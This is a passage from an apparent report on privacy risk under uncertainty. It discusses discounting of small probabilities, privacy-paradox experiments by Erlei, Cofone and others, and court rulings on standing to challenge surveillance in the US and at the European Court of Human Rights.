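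Timidity looks more sensible but also has strange results. One timid approach limits how bad things can get, so making a disaster bigger hardly matters once it is near the limit. Kosonen gives an example with two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. The first creates a large number of miserable lives on heads and gives one person a lollipop on tails. The second creates far more miserable lives on heads but gives two people lollipops on tails. If the first disaster is close to the limit, the extra lollipop can make the second option better on this approach.

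Monton's threshold avoids that result but creates a different problem. Suppose a company ignores risks below 1 in a million and is choosing between two systems. One has a 1.1 in a million chance of leaking a single email address. The other has a 0.9 in a million chance of leaking the medical records of everyone in the country. The company would count the first risk but ignore the second, so it would choose the system that could leak everyone's medical records.

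Beckstead and Thomas find all three responses uncomfortable. They are least inclined to accept non-transitivity, but think readers could reasonably take it more seriously after seeing the drawbacks of the other two.

### Which small chances to ignore

As with the two kinds of asbestos, the effect of ignoring small probabilities depends on what counts as one outcome. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some large number. If there are a million equally likely results, a player who ignored every chance below 1 in 1,000 would ignore them all, although the game is obviously worth playing.

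One repair, which Beckstead and Thomas call *tail discounting*, is to rank the results and ignore only the extremes. The player would leave out the best 0.1% and the worst 0.1% and expect to win about $500,000. But Kosonen shows that a series of choices can lead people who follow this rule to pay for something they could have kept for free.

Another repair is to group outcomes until each group is likely enough to count. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends Monton's approach, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Restated in terms of losses, the example involves a 1 in 1.5 million chance of losing $10 million and the same chance of losing $1. With a threshold of 1 in a million, a person would ignore both. Grouped together, they become a 1 in 750,000 chance of losing $5 million on average, which is above the threshold and has an expected harm of nearly $7. Adding the $1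 loss therefore makes the person take the $10 million loss into account. The essay proposes grouping only losses of similar size, but concedes that this fails if there are millions of possible results and each is a hundred times larger than the last.

Nicolausian discounting means ignoring small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that no repair will work, because any precise procedure for deciding which small chances to ignore either lets some tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate the decision again or leads to circular preferences. Someone with circular preferences likes A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. They might pay a dollar for each swap and end up with what they had at the start, three dollars poorer. Cibinel adds that letting the threshold vary with the situation leads to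 the same two problems.

This is a serious problem for a general theory of rational choice, but it matters much less to the user of a weather app. In the earlier example, the chance of misuse was 1 in 500 a year and the loss was $5,000. Monton and a reckless person would both take that risk into account, and neither would find it overwhelming.

### Records that outlast the government

A harder case is that a future government might use today's records against people. The blogger wichtfx, in *Nothing to Hide, Until You Do*, points out that a new government inherits the databases of the old one. Officials once had to find witnesses and seize papers to build a prosecution, but evidence that someone donated to a cause or went to a protest may now be on file before anyone bans either.

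A government's misuse of records it inherited could be a catastrophe for the people involved, and it has happened. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used existing population registers, which recorded religion, to help find Jews. Such misuse may sound far-fetched in a stable democracy, but this precedent distinguishes it from a Pascal's mugging. The Dutch case doesn't show how often such abuse happens, and there seems to be no count of how many governments have misused inherited records.

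Even rough numbers give a sense of the risk. Suppose a hostile government has a 1% chance each year of coming to power and searching old records. Over 50 years, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. If such a government would punish 1 person in 1,000 for something in their records, a given person's risk is about 1 in 2,500. If the yearly chance is only 1 in 10,000, the person's risk is about 1 in 200,000.

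*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) suggests that people shouldn't dismiss risks of 1 in a million or more as Pascal's muggings, because they routinely take precautions against such risks. For example, a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airlines still train pilots to handle it. Both estimates for stored records are above 1 in a million. If punishment is as bad as losing $1 million, the expected harm over 50 years is between $5 and $400. The expected harm rises to between $500 and $40,000 for a member of a group that a hostile government would be likely to target, if their chance of punishment is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

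So this case belongs with the ordinary risks whose probability is known only as a range, although, as in the mugging, the estimates rest on very little evidence. A reader who replied to the 2022 essay argued that weak evidence is the real warning sign, since a tiny probability can be respectable if it comes from good data, as with asteroid strikes. Such weak evidence is a good reason to use a wide range and to distrust anyone who keeps describing worse governments to push the total up, but not to set the probability to zero.

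Some campaigners make the opposite mistake. In the comments on Private Internet Access's *Collected Private Data Will Always Be Abused, With Mathematical Certainty*, a reader defends the title by arguing that if data lasts forever, even a small chance of abuse by each holder makes abuse inevitable. At 1% a year, the chance of abuse passes 99.9% within 1,000 years, but the person in the records would have died long before then. The argument also assumes that the yearly chance doesn't fall over time. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total chance of abuse would never reach 2%.

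Danks's second objection also applies to deleting records, which, like replacing a single app, may not keep the information out of the wrong hands. Once in power, a hostile government could order phone companies to start tracking everyone, but it couldn't easily recreate a record of what people did before they had any reason to hide it. If a charity erased its donor records after two years instead of keeping them for 50, the chance that a hostile government would find a particular donation there would fall from about 40% to 2%.

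## What people do when the risk to their data is uncertain

Few people estimate the expected harm before they tap "allow". Many who say they care about privacy give their data away for very little in return. This gap between stated concern and behavior is known as the *privacy paradox*.

Loyalty cards are the usual example. In the 2004 survey mentioned earlier, about 89% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, yet 87.5% of those people had signed up for a shop's loyalty card, according to *Uncertainty, Identification, And Privacy* (Rivenbark, 2010), an economics dissertation. Cofone describes a similar result from an experiment with two shops, one of which asked for more sensitive data. People tended to buy from the cheaper shop even if it asked for the more sensitive data, and had no preference when the prices were equal.

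The price people put on their data also depends on how researchers ask. *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) compared how much money people would accept to disclose information with how much they would pay to protect it. According to Cofone, the first amount was on average more than five times the second, while the usual ratio for other goods is about three. The order of the options also mattered: when people chose between a $10 gift card and a $12 card that gave less privacy, 58% took the $12 card if it was listed second and 73% if it was listed first.

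Daniel Solove denies that there is a paradox. In Cofone's summary, Solove argues that researchers have confused people's general attitudes with their particular decisions. A person can value privacy highly and still decide that a supermarket's record of their groceries is no great threat, just as someone can think road safety is very important and still drive to the shops. In one study that Cofone cites, people did distinguish between kinds of data, valuing offline details, such as their date of birth, about three times as highly as their browsing history.

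Solove's objection explains how people can hold both views without contradicting themselves, but not how they judge a threat they can't see or why the order of two gift cards should affect their choice.

### Present bias, uncertainty and resignation

*Present bias* is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever happens now. Suppose changing an app's settings takes $3 worth of effort and prevents $5 of expected harm next year. A present-biased person counts anything in the future at, say, half its value. When they consider changing the settings next month, they compare $1.50 of effort with $2.50 of harm and decide to do it. When the day comes, the effort counts in full, so they compare $3 with $2.50 and put it off. They could repeat this every month without changing their mind about privacy.

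Cofone thinks people are responding to uncertainty instead, and draws on economists who have shown that this can look a lot like present bias. Suppose a company offers you $100 now or $130 in a year. You think the company is equally likely to be sound, in which case it will certainly survive, or shaky, with a 50% chance of going bust each year. Overall, it has a 75% chance of lasting the year, so the $130 is worth $97.50 on average and you take the $100.

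Now suppose both payments are a year later. The $100 is worth $75 on average. The company has a 62.5% chance of lasting two years, so the $130 is worth about $81, and you choose to wait for it. You seem impatient only when the money is close. But if the company survives the first year, it is more likely to be sound, and you will still want to wait for the $130. A present-biased person would then be tempted to abandon the plan and take the $100.

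Users have to weigh the definite nuisance of changing their privacy settings against a distant, vague harm that may not happen. Cofone argues that people understandably give the harm less weight.

*Resignation* means that people want privacy but believe they have already lost control of their data, so they see no point in trying to protect it. They may look indifferent because, like people who don't care about privacy, they don't change their settings.

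These explanations call for different remedies. Present-biased people need protective default settings or ways to commit themselves in advance. Uncertain people need better information and the chance to change their minds later. Resigned people need effective protection and some reason to trust it.

### A known chance of a leak and a vague one

The shopping experiment by Erlei and colleagues is the most direct test of how uncertainty affects these decisions. Participants chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a personalised one worth 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. To get the personalised basket, they had to submit three facts about themselves and accept some chance of losing 30 coins later.

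When the chance of the loss was a known 30%, the personalised basket was worth

35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins

on average, or 6 more than the standard one. For those who knew only the range of 10% to 50%, the worst case was 50%, at which the personalised basket was worth 35 − 15 = 20 coins, the same as the standard one. So even someone who assumed the worst had no financial reason to refuse it, unless they disliked gambling.

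Erlei and colleagues also varied the source of the loss. In two versions, it came from a leak to a pricing algorithm, either of data about people's preferences, such as their attitude to risk, or of demographic data (age, gender and income range). In a neutral version, a random lottery decided who had to pay a surcharge of the same size. People in the neutral version also had to submit demographic data, so reluctance to hand it over can't explain why they behaved differently from those whose demographic data could leak.

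These are the shares of people who chose the personalised basket:

| Source of the possible loss | Known 30% chance | Chance between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral lottery | about 50% | 56% |
| Leak of preference data | about 50% | 42% |
| Leak of demographic data | about 50% | 34% |

The threat of a leak deterred many people when the odds were vague, but made no detectable difference when they knew the odds. The result for preference data is only just statistically significant by the usual test, while the result for demographic data is much stronger. The difference between the two kinds of data could easily be due to chance. Each group had only about 100 people, so each percentage could be off by roughly ten points in either direction, and the study could have missed a modest effect of leaks under known odds.

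Vague odds deterred people only when the loss came from a leak. Ordinary ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described, doesn't fit these results, because it should also have put people off the vague lottery, which 56% accepted, at least as many as accepted the known one.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that vague odds made people pessimistic, and that they also disliked leaks for reasons other than money. At a known 30% chance of a leak, someone would refuse the personalised basket only if they were willing to give up more than 6 coins, or 12 cents, to avoid that risk. If they feared the chance was really 50%, the basket would have no financial advantage, and the slightest dislike of leaks would be enough for them to refuse it. In a questionnaire afterwards, people in the leak versions reported feeling more betrayed by a leak than people in the neutral version felt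 about losing the lottery, by about one point on a five-point scale.

This explanation has a gap. About half the participants refused a favourable bet even at a known 30%, presumably because they disliked risk. If vague odds had made everyone more pessimistic, more people should have refused the vague lottery too. So the pessimism would have to be specific to leaks. That is possible, since people may trust a lottery to be fair but suspect that a company will be careless with their data.

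The experiment was also much simpler than a real decision about privacy. The most anyone could lose from a leak was 60 cents, they would find out almost immediately whether they had lost it, and no outsider got their data. People might react more strongly if another person could read their data, or less strongly if the harm was years away.

### Paying for certainty

Participants then bid from 0 to 30 coins for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round of shopping, or no surcharge in the neutral version. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them, because the bid affects whether they buy but not how much they pay.

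People who had chosen personalisation in the first round bid more for the label than the others did, 17.7 coins on average compared with 13.6, when they should have bid less. The label was worth 15 coins to someone who would otherwise choose the standard basket, because it let them have 35 coins safely instead of 20. To someone who would choose the personalised basket anyway, at a known 30% chance of a leak, it was worth only 9 coins on average, plus whatever they would pay to avoid the unpleasantness of a leak. Anyone who paid 17 coins for the label would end up with 18, which is less than the 20 they could have had from the standard basket.

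Erlei and colleagues conclude that people will pay well for trustworthy information about privacy. But bids were about as high in the neutral version, where the label protected only money. The average bid was also close to the middle of the scale, as you would expect if many people weren't sure how much to bid and chose a middle value.

People could change their bids once they knew whether they had been unlucky, and these changes are better evidence that they cared about leaks. After a leak, the average bid rose by 3.7 coins for preference data and 2.9 for demographic data. After an unlucky lottery draw, the average bid fell slightly, although the financial loss was the same.

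Real labels would probably attract lower bids. This one was guaranteed to be right, and app stores' privacy labels are wrong so often that few people would have reason to trust them as much.

### Going back after a leak

The odds of choosing personalisation in the second round were about six times as high for people whose data had leaked in the first round as for everyone else. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may care less about leaks after experiencing one, because they have become used to them or resigned to them.

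A simpler explanation is that only people who had chosen personalisation in the first round could suffer a leak, and these people probably liked it more to begin with. The comparison doesn't adjust for their first choice. Suppose 300 of 600 people choose personalisation and 90 of them suffer a leak. In the second round, 85% of the first-round users choose it again, whether or not their data leaked, and 35% of the others try it. Then 85% of the people with leaks choose personalisation, compared with 56% of everyone else, so their odds are about 4.5 times as high even though the leaks had no effect.

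Resignation may still play a part, but most of the sixfold difference could arise without it. The result suggests that leaks scared few people away. A fairer test would compare first-round users who suffered a leak with those who didn't, since leaks occurred at random among them.

### Studies that found something different

Other researchers have found that vagueness makes people less careful with their data, or makes no difference. *Uncertainty, Ambiguity and Privacy* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2005) reports another part of the 2004 survey, in which people were asked to imagine that a marketing company wanted to buy 13 kinds of information about them, and that they couldn't know or control how the company would use it. They named a price for each kind or wrote "never". Of the 118 who answered about their Social Security number, 97 said they would never sell it, compared with 21 of the 119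 who answered about their full name.

The survey then described the payment as a discount on a $500 purchase. For most kinds of information, significantly more people accepted, including some who had earlier asked for more than $500 or refused to sell at any price. Acquisti and Grossklags take this as evidence against the general belief that people avoid ambiguity, because respondents gave up something of uncertain value for a definite discount.

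However, both offers were equally vague about what would happen to the data. Nobody got an offer with known odds, so the survey can't show whether vagueness raised or lowered the value people put on their data. It does show that the wording of an offer can change people's answers a great deal when the consequences are vague. The offers were also imaginary, so people lost nothing by refusing them. A later article on the survey, *An Online Survey Experiment on Ambiguity and Privacy* (Acquisti and Grossklags, 2012), reports that the participants' gender accounted for most of the difference between the two offers, so the effect of wording may not apply to people in general.

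*Privacy Risks in Digital Markets* (Sachs and Schnurr, 2022) compared known and unknown odds with real information at stake. In the version Sachs and Schnurr describe in their preliminary results, 172 students took a logic test and then chose between two bags of coloured chips, knowing the mix of colours in only one. The chip drawn from their bag decided whether other people would learn their score. The chance of disclosure was about 10% for students whose chips came in ten colours and about 50% for those whose chips came in two.

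On average, students who wanted to keep their score private preferred the bag with known odds when the chance of disclosure was low, and the bag with unknown odds when it was high. A student who knows there is a 50% chance of embarrassment may choose the unknown bag in the hope that its odds are better.

The same could happen in a market. If half of a company's customers had suffered a leak, the company would want to keep quiet about it, and some customers might prefer not to know. Sachs and Schnurr conclude that competition may not be enough to make companies disclose high risks, and that the law may have to require them to.

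In an experiment by Rivenbark, people played a game in which they could contribute money to a common pool and face punishment, and then named a price for giving up their privacy. They generally thought bad outcomes were more likely if their information wasn't confidential. Once Rivenbark accounted for those beliefs, their choices were consistent with treating uncertain odds like any others. But the participants also showed no significant aversion to ambiguity in Ellsberg's urn problem. They may have been unusually relaxed about unknown odds in general, in which case we can learn less about privacy from their behaviour.

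### What might reconcile the results

Vague odds may matter mainly because they let people form their own estimate, which the situation then pushes up or down. In the shopping experiment, the instructions warned people about a leak and mentioned a figure as high as 50%, so they may have feared the worst. The marketing survey drew attention to a discount. The students who faced a 50% chance of disclosure had more reason to hope for better odds from the unknown bag than those who faced 10%. This explanation would also fit Rivenbark's finding that beliefs explain people's choices without any further dislike of uncertainty.

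Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that people are more pessimistic about vague odds when they can compare them with clearer ones. Sachs and Schnurr's students saw the known and unknown bags side by side, but each person in the shopping experiment saw only the exact chance or only the range. The lack of a comparison may be why so many people accepted the vague lottery, but it makes their reluctance to risk a vague leak harder to explain.

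People may also react differently to a vague threat if they can avoid thinking about it. Svirsky (2025) ran an experiment in which people could earn more by sharing their Facebook profile with whoever was running the survey. Even people willing to pay for privacy could "close their eyes" and give their data away cheaply. Participants in the shopping experiment couldn't ignore the risk this way, because they had to answer questions about the rules before they could start. The weather app's users are closer to Svirsky's participants, because they can get a forecast without thinking about leaks, which the permission screen doesn't mention.

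These explanations are all after-the-fact guesses, and one based on shifting beliefs could fit almost any result. Researchers could test it by asking people to estimate the chance of a leak before they choose. They could also offer everyone the same deal but show some people the exact odds, show others a range, and let the rest decide whether to see the odds.

### Choosing now or waiting for more information

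Cofone tried to separate temptation from uncertainty by letting people postpone their decision. The 357 American participants filled in a short survey and could then choose between a $5 and a $7 Starbucks voucher. If they took the $7 voucher, their name and favourite drink would appear on a promotional website. They could choose immediately or wait a week for an email with more details about the website, and the voucher arrived later either way.

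People who know they give in to temptation will want to commit early, like dieters who keep biscuits out of the house, while people who are uncertain will want to wait for the email, since keeping both choices open has option value. To see whether people valued early commitment or open choices more, Cofone made one group's vouchers $1 smaller if they waited and another group's $1 smaller if they decided immediately. A control group could do either at no cost.

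| | $1 charge for waiting | No charge | $1 charge for deciding now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the private voucher now | 24 (20%) | 30 (25%) | 12 (10%) |
| Chose the public voucher now | 77 (65%) | 63 (53%) | 35 (29%) |
| Postponed the choice | 17 (14%) | 26 (22%) | 73 (61%) |
| Total | 118 | 119 | 120 |

Cofone points out that 14% of people paid a dollar to keep their options open, while 10% paid a dollar to commit themselves to privacy. Charging for an immediate decision raised the share who waited by 39 percentage points, while charging for waiting lowered it by only 7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and so were responding mainly to uncertainty, not temptation.

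The 10% are the 12 people, out of 120 in that group, who chose the private voucher immediately. Another 35 also gave up a dollar to decide immediately, which brings the total to 47, or 39%. Cofone has a good reason to leave out these 35. They chose to publish their names, so they can't have been protecting themselves from the temptation to do so. They probably just wanted to finish and thought avoiding another email was worth a dollar.

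The same may be true of the 12. About 26% of the people who paid to decide immediately chose the private voucher, compared with 32% of those who decided immediately in the control group. If people were paying to lock in their privacy, the voucher should have been especially popular among those who paid. So there is hardly any sign that people wanted to commit themselves, which supports Cofone's case against temptation. But more people paid a dollar to decide immediately than paid a dollar to wait, which counts against the idea that they mainly wanted more information.

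The dollar itself could also explain why so many people waited. When deciding immediately cost a dollar, anyone who waited got a bigger voucher, whether or not they wanted to read about the website. Charging for waiting seemed to have a much weaker effect, reducing the share who waited by 7 percentage points, compared with a 39-point drop in immediate decisions when those cost a dollar. But only 22% of the control group waited, while 78% decided immediately, so the charge for waiting had fewer people to influence. The effects were much closer as proportions, because the charges changed the choices of about half the people who would otherwise have decided immediately and about a third of those who would otherwise have waited.

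The design also limited temptation, because nobody could get a voucher immediately. Even people who waited for the email made their choice before the vouchers went out. Someone who can't resist a free coffee today may easily turn down two extra dollars next week. Cofone also notes that the experiment concerned only the temptation to disclose data, and that people may still be tempted to use an app that collects it.

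A better test of uncertainty would keep the vouchers the same and change how much the email promised to reveal. If people were waiting for information, more of them should wait for a detailed account of the website than for a simple reminder.

Uncertainty doesn't always lead people to share more, even if Cofone is right that it drives these choices. In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, it made them share less. An unknown harm may turn out to be larger or smaller than people expect, so uncertainty alone is no reason to give the harm less weight. Cofone's account works best for people who have no figure for the risk and can see only the effort of protecting themselves.

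### Resignation

Surveys suggest that resignation is common. In 2015, Joseph Turow, Michael Hennessy and Nora Draper reported that 58% of the Americans they surveyed wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had accepted that they had little. In the 2023 Pew survey mentioned earlier, about six in ten people doubted that anything they did to manage their privacy would make much difference.

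These are survey answers, so they don't show that people leave their settings alone out of resignation. Someone who can't be bothered to change them may find it more comfortable to say that it wouldn't help. To tell resigned people from indifferent ones, a researcher could offer them protection that clearly works, since only the resigned should want it. The label in the shopping experiment offered such protection, and people bid a lot for it, but they bid about as much to avoid a surcharge unrelated to privacy.

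Resigned people may be right that giving up one app is pointless while their other apps sell the same data, and they can still care a great deal about the harm. But they would be wrong to assume that no other action, such as supporting a law that applied to every app, could help.

### Optimism about one's own risk

Other people do nothing because they think the harm won't happen to them. The evidence for this is fairly old. Cofone cites a comparison of the 2004 survey answers with official American figures, in which more than 70% of people underestimated how likely identity theft was. This shows that people misjudged the risk in general, but *optimism bias* usually means, more narrowly, believing that you are safer than other people like you. Hichang Cho and colleagues found this in a 2010 survey of internet users in Singapore, who on average judged themselves less vulnerable to online privacy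 risks than others.

Some people who claim to be safer than average are right. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 have a 1% chance of identity theft and the other ten have an 11% chance. The average is 2%, so 90 of them would be right to say their risk is below average. If everyone's estimates of their own risk average less than 2%, there must be a bias, but even then nobody can tell from the survey which people are mistaken.

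Optimism is hard to reconcile with the pessimism that Erlei and colleagues suspect in their participants. People may be hopeful about a risk until someone describes it to them and then become fearful, but no study here followed the same people through that change.

Optimists and resigned people may both leave their settings alone, but they need different information. Learning the true rate of identity theft might persuade an optimist to spend ten minutes on the settings. A resigned person may already believe the rate is high, and would want to know whether changing the settings would reduce their risk.

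## How courts treat people who cannot prove they were watched

People who object to being watched sometimes go to court. A judge usually asks first whether the surveillance has affected them, but often only those conducting it know.

Suppose a secret programme intercepts the calls of 10 of the 100 lawyers who represent terrorism suspects, and no outsider knows which 10. Each lawyer then has a 10% chance of being watched. A court that hears only people who were probably watched will turn all 100 away, even if everyone agrees that the programme exists. If the court instead hears anyone with a 10% chance, it will hear all 100, including 90 who were not watched.

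Deciding who may sue is also separate from deciding whether the risk is real. A judge's ruling on whether the lawyers may sue doesn't establish whether anyone listened to them.

### The Army's files

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies". To have *standing* to sue there, a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, an injury caused by the defendant that the court could remedy.

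The US Supreme Court first applied this rule to a surveillance programme's chilling effect in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). After the Detroit riots of 1967, the US Army began collecting information about public activities that might lead to disorder. Most of it came from newspapers and other publications, but agents also went to public meetings and reported who spoke and how many people came. The Army kept the reports in a computer data bank in Maryland. A group of civilians sued, arguing that the mere existence of the system discouraged people from speaking freely.

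The plaintiffs lost by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". The people who had won earlier cases about chilling effects had been subject to a rule, like the teachers who could lose their jobs over their political acts. The Army hadn't ordered these plaintiffs to do anything. Burger also thought that Congress, not the courts, should supervise how much information the Army gathered. By then, Congress had held hearings, and the Army had cut the system back and destroyed some of the records.

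The plaintiffs' lawyer had further weakened their case by admitting that the plaintiffs weren't "cowed and chilled" themselves, but were speaking for millions of less courageous Americans. Burger replied that people can't sue over injuries to others. This rule is a problem because the people most frightened by surveillance are presumably the least likely to sue the Army. Evidence of chilling effects across a population wouldn't have helped either, since it can't show that a particular plaintiff held back.

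Justice William Douglas, dissenting, described a much more intrusive programme. He repeated allegations that undercover agents had infiltrated civilian groups and that the Army had files on nearly every activist political group in the country. The case ended before a trial could establish which description was right.

### Five guesses in a row

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress added this section in 2008 to let the government target foreigners abroad without showing that each was the agent of a foreign power. The defendant, James Clapper, gave his misleading answer to the Senate two weeks after the ruling.

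The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists, human rights workers and others who regularly phoned and emailed likely targets. They sued on the day the section became law, arguing that there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept their conversations. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a majority of five, replied that a future injury must be "certainly impending". In his view the plaintiffs were making five guesses:

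- The government would target their foreign contacts.
- It would use Section 702 and not some other power.
- The special court that oversees this surveillance would approve.
- The government would succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages.
- The intercepted messages would include some to or from the plaintiffs.

A long chain of guesses can still be likely to hold if each guess is very likely to be right. If each has a 95% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is 77%, compared with 3% if each has a 50% chance. Alito gave no figures, but Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the links were strong. In 2011 the government made 1,676 applications to the special court and withdrew two. The court approved the rest, 30 of them with changes. Under the older law, according to one of the lawyers, the government had intercepted about 10,000 phone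 calls and 20,000 emails involving a single client. The government had the motive and the equipment to continue.

Unlike the others, the second guess is about which law the government would use, not whether it would listen. Alito held that even someone who could prove an interception was coming would have to show that it would be done under Section 702. Each additional secret power a government has therefore makes the others harder to challenge.

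Breyer would have required a "reasonable probability" or "high probability" of interception. He pointed out that courts often act on uncertain predictions, and would hardly deny standing to homeowners below an unlawful dam because the risk of a flood was 60% rather than 90%. The majority conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk", but thought the plaintiffs had not shown that either. "Certainly impending" therefore doesn't mean 100%, but it is unclear what probability it does require.

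The plaintiffs also argued that they were already paying for precautions, such as travelling to talk to people in person. The earlier formula counts holding back in this way as a harm in its own right, but Alito wouldn't. If he did, he said, anyone could get into court for the price of a plane ticket. Breyer compared the plaintiffs to alfalfa farmers whom the Court had allowed to sue partly because they would have to test their crops for genes from nearby genetically modified fields. The majority answered that the farmers had evidence that growers were planting the modified seed in all the main seed-producing areas and that bees carry pollen at least two to ten miles. That is a fair distinction, but the farmers could get their evidence because it wasn't classified, as information about surveillance is.

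### A false flag in a drawer

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the plaintiffs could prove that a company had profiled them. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an alert that flagged possible terrorists and drug traffickers among their customers. It compared only first and last names with a government list, not dates of birth. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a dealership refused to sell him a car.

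Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, and a jury awarded each of them about $7,300. Both sides had agreed that TransUnion sent only 1,853 of these people's reports to other businesses during the seven months the case covered. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the other 6,332 people had no standing to claim damages. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. The Court saw an injury only where a profile had been passed on, although in this report's terms TransUnion had profiled all 8,185 people.

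The 6,332 also argued that the alerts had put them at risk. Kavanaugh imagined a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, she has no reason to sue. A person facing a risk that is "sufficiently imminent and substantial" can ask a court for an order to prevent the harm. But someone seeking damages must show more than the risk itself, such as distress at learning of it. There was no evidence that the 6,332 had known about their alerts.

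The best argument for the 6,332 people who couldn't prove that TransUnion had sent out their reports was statistical. The claim period was 46 months, but the agreed figures covered only seven, during which TransUnion sent out 23% of the class's reports. If each person had the same independent chance in every other seven-month period, about 76% of the 6,332 would have had a report sent out during the remaining 39 months. The true share was probably lower, because everyone in the class had requested a copy of their report during those seven months, which people tend to do when they are about to borrow, and some people rarely borrow. Kavanaugh called the statistical argument "a serious argument", but said the lawyers should have contacted people to find out. So a court can have good reason to think that many of the people in a case were harmed, and still award them nothing because it can't tell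 which ones were.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals. He argued that for centuries people could sue over a violation of their own legal rights without proving any loss, as landowners can over trespass, and that only people suing over a duty owed to the whole community had to show damage. On this view, TransUnion owed each person an accurate file and broke that duty 8,185 times. His argument resembles the philosophical claim that secret profiling can wrong people without harming them. Justice Elena Kagan objected in a separate dissent, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*, that the Court had never before barred a specific group from suing when Congress had allowed it to.

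### Stolen data

People whose data has been stolen know that a stranger has it, but not whether the stranger will use it. The law firm Reed Smith (2013) predicted that companies would rely on *Clapper* to defeat claims for the cost of credit monitoring after a breach. The firm also noted that victims' lawyers argue much as Breyer did, by pointing to the thieves' motive, opportunity and past behaviour.

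American appeals courts have accepted that argument in some cases and rejected it in others. They commonly ask whether the thieves were after the data, whether anyone has already misused part of it, and how sensitive it is. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), one of these courts let a former employee sue after a criminal gang had posted her records on the dark web, although nobody had yet used them for fraud. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance* (2025), another let people claim damages if their stolen driving licence numbers had appeared on the dark web, but not if the numbers had only been stolen. Numbers that were only stolen are quite close to Kavanaugh's letter in the drawer, since the thief had taken them but hadn't shown them to anyone. State courts don't have to follow Article III, so some people whom federal courts turn away can still sue there.

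### Suing over a law in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 states of the Council of Europe. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. As in the United States, people normally have to show that a measure directly affected them before they count as a "victim".

The Court made an exception in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). A German law let the authorities open mail and tap phones, in some cases without ever telling the people concerned. The applicants feared that the authorities might have watched them, for example while they were representing clients. Germany replied that it had never done so, even by mixing up a phone number.

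The judges decided unanimously that the applicants could complain anyway. If people couldn't challenge surveillance because they didn't know about it, a state could take away their Article 8 rights just by keeping the surveillance secret. The judges also thought that the "menace of surveillance" restricted everyone who used the post or telephone. The plaintiffs in *Laird* had lost with much the same argument about the Army's files.

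The Court accepted the applicants as "victims" who could bring a case, even though they had probably never been under surveillance. It then ruled against them because it found that the German law had enough safeguards and so violated nobody's rights.

The Court was inconsistent in later judgments about how far this exception went. In some, it required a "reasonable likelihood" that the security services had collected information about the applicant, while in others it considered only whether the law existed. It settled the matter in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov ran a publishing company and led the St Petersburg branch of a group that monitored press freedom. He complained that Russian phone companies had to install equipment that let the security services listen to calls. He couldn't prove that anyone had listened to his, and the Russian courts had said that installing the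 equipment didn't in itself infringe his privacy.

Under *Zakharov*, the Court considers whether the law could apply to the applicant, either because it targets a group they belong to or because it allows the interception of anyone's communications. It also considers whether people who suspect surveillance have an effective remedy in their own country. If no such remedy exists, the applicant doesn't have to show any risk. Otherwise, they must show that their own situation puts them "potentially at risk".

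Russian surveillance law applied to every mobile phone user and offered no effective remedy, so Zakharov qualified to bring a claim. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy*, the judges also found unanimously that the system violated Article 8. They didn't find that anyone had tapped his phone. One judge argued in a separate opinion that the Court should have developed the "reasonable likelihood" test instead.

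The Court has since applied the same reasoning to other kinds of surveillance. *Terrorism Surveillance measures* (2025), a summary by the Court's registry, describes a 2021 case about bulk interception in Sweden, in which the possibility of interception was enough to bring a complaint because Swedish remedies were limited. The judges held that Article 8 applies from the first interception, but that the interference grows as computers select messages, analysts read them and officials use the results. This is a compromise between the control and access accounts of privacy. In a 2024 case against France, people facing prosecution over data from a closed messaging network could complain without proving that they had used it, because doing so would have meant incriminating themselves.

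*Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026) concerned secret agents rather than intercepted messages. Bulgarian rules let a state agency place such agents inside private organisations, though according to ACA-Europe the agents may not use covert surveillance equipment. The association Green Alliance challenged the rules without showing that the agency had ever placed an agent inside it. According to Strasbourg Observers (2026), the Court held that the existence of the rules was itself an interference, and saw no need to ask whether the association was at particular risk. It then ruled against the rules because they lacked safeguards. The agents seem much like the Army's in *Laird*, where the people targeted never got a ruling on whether the programme was lawful.

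Two other judgments from 2026 dealt with people who couldn't find out what officials had done. In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary*, the state ran secret "integrity tests" on people who had no access to the information and no effective independent body to hear their complaints. *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* was about a security agency's refusal to disclose information. The Court found a violation of Article 8, but held that the finding was itself enough compensation for any non-financial harm. Courts can much more easily accept claims from people who can't prove they were watched when no one has to pay them damages.

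### Whether secrecy should lower the burden of proof

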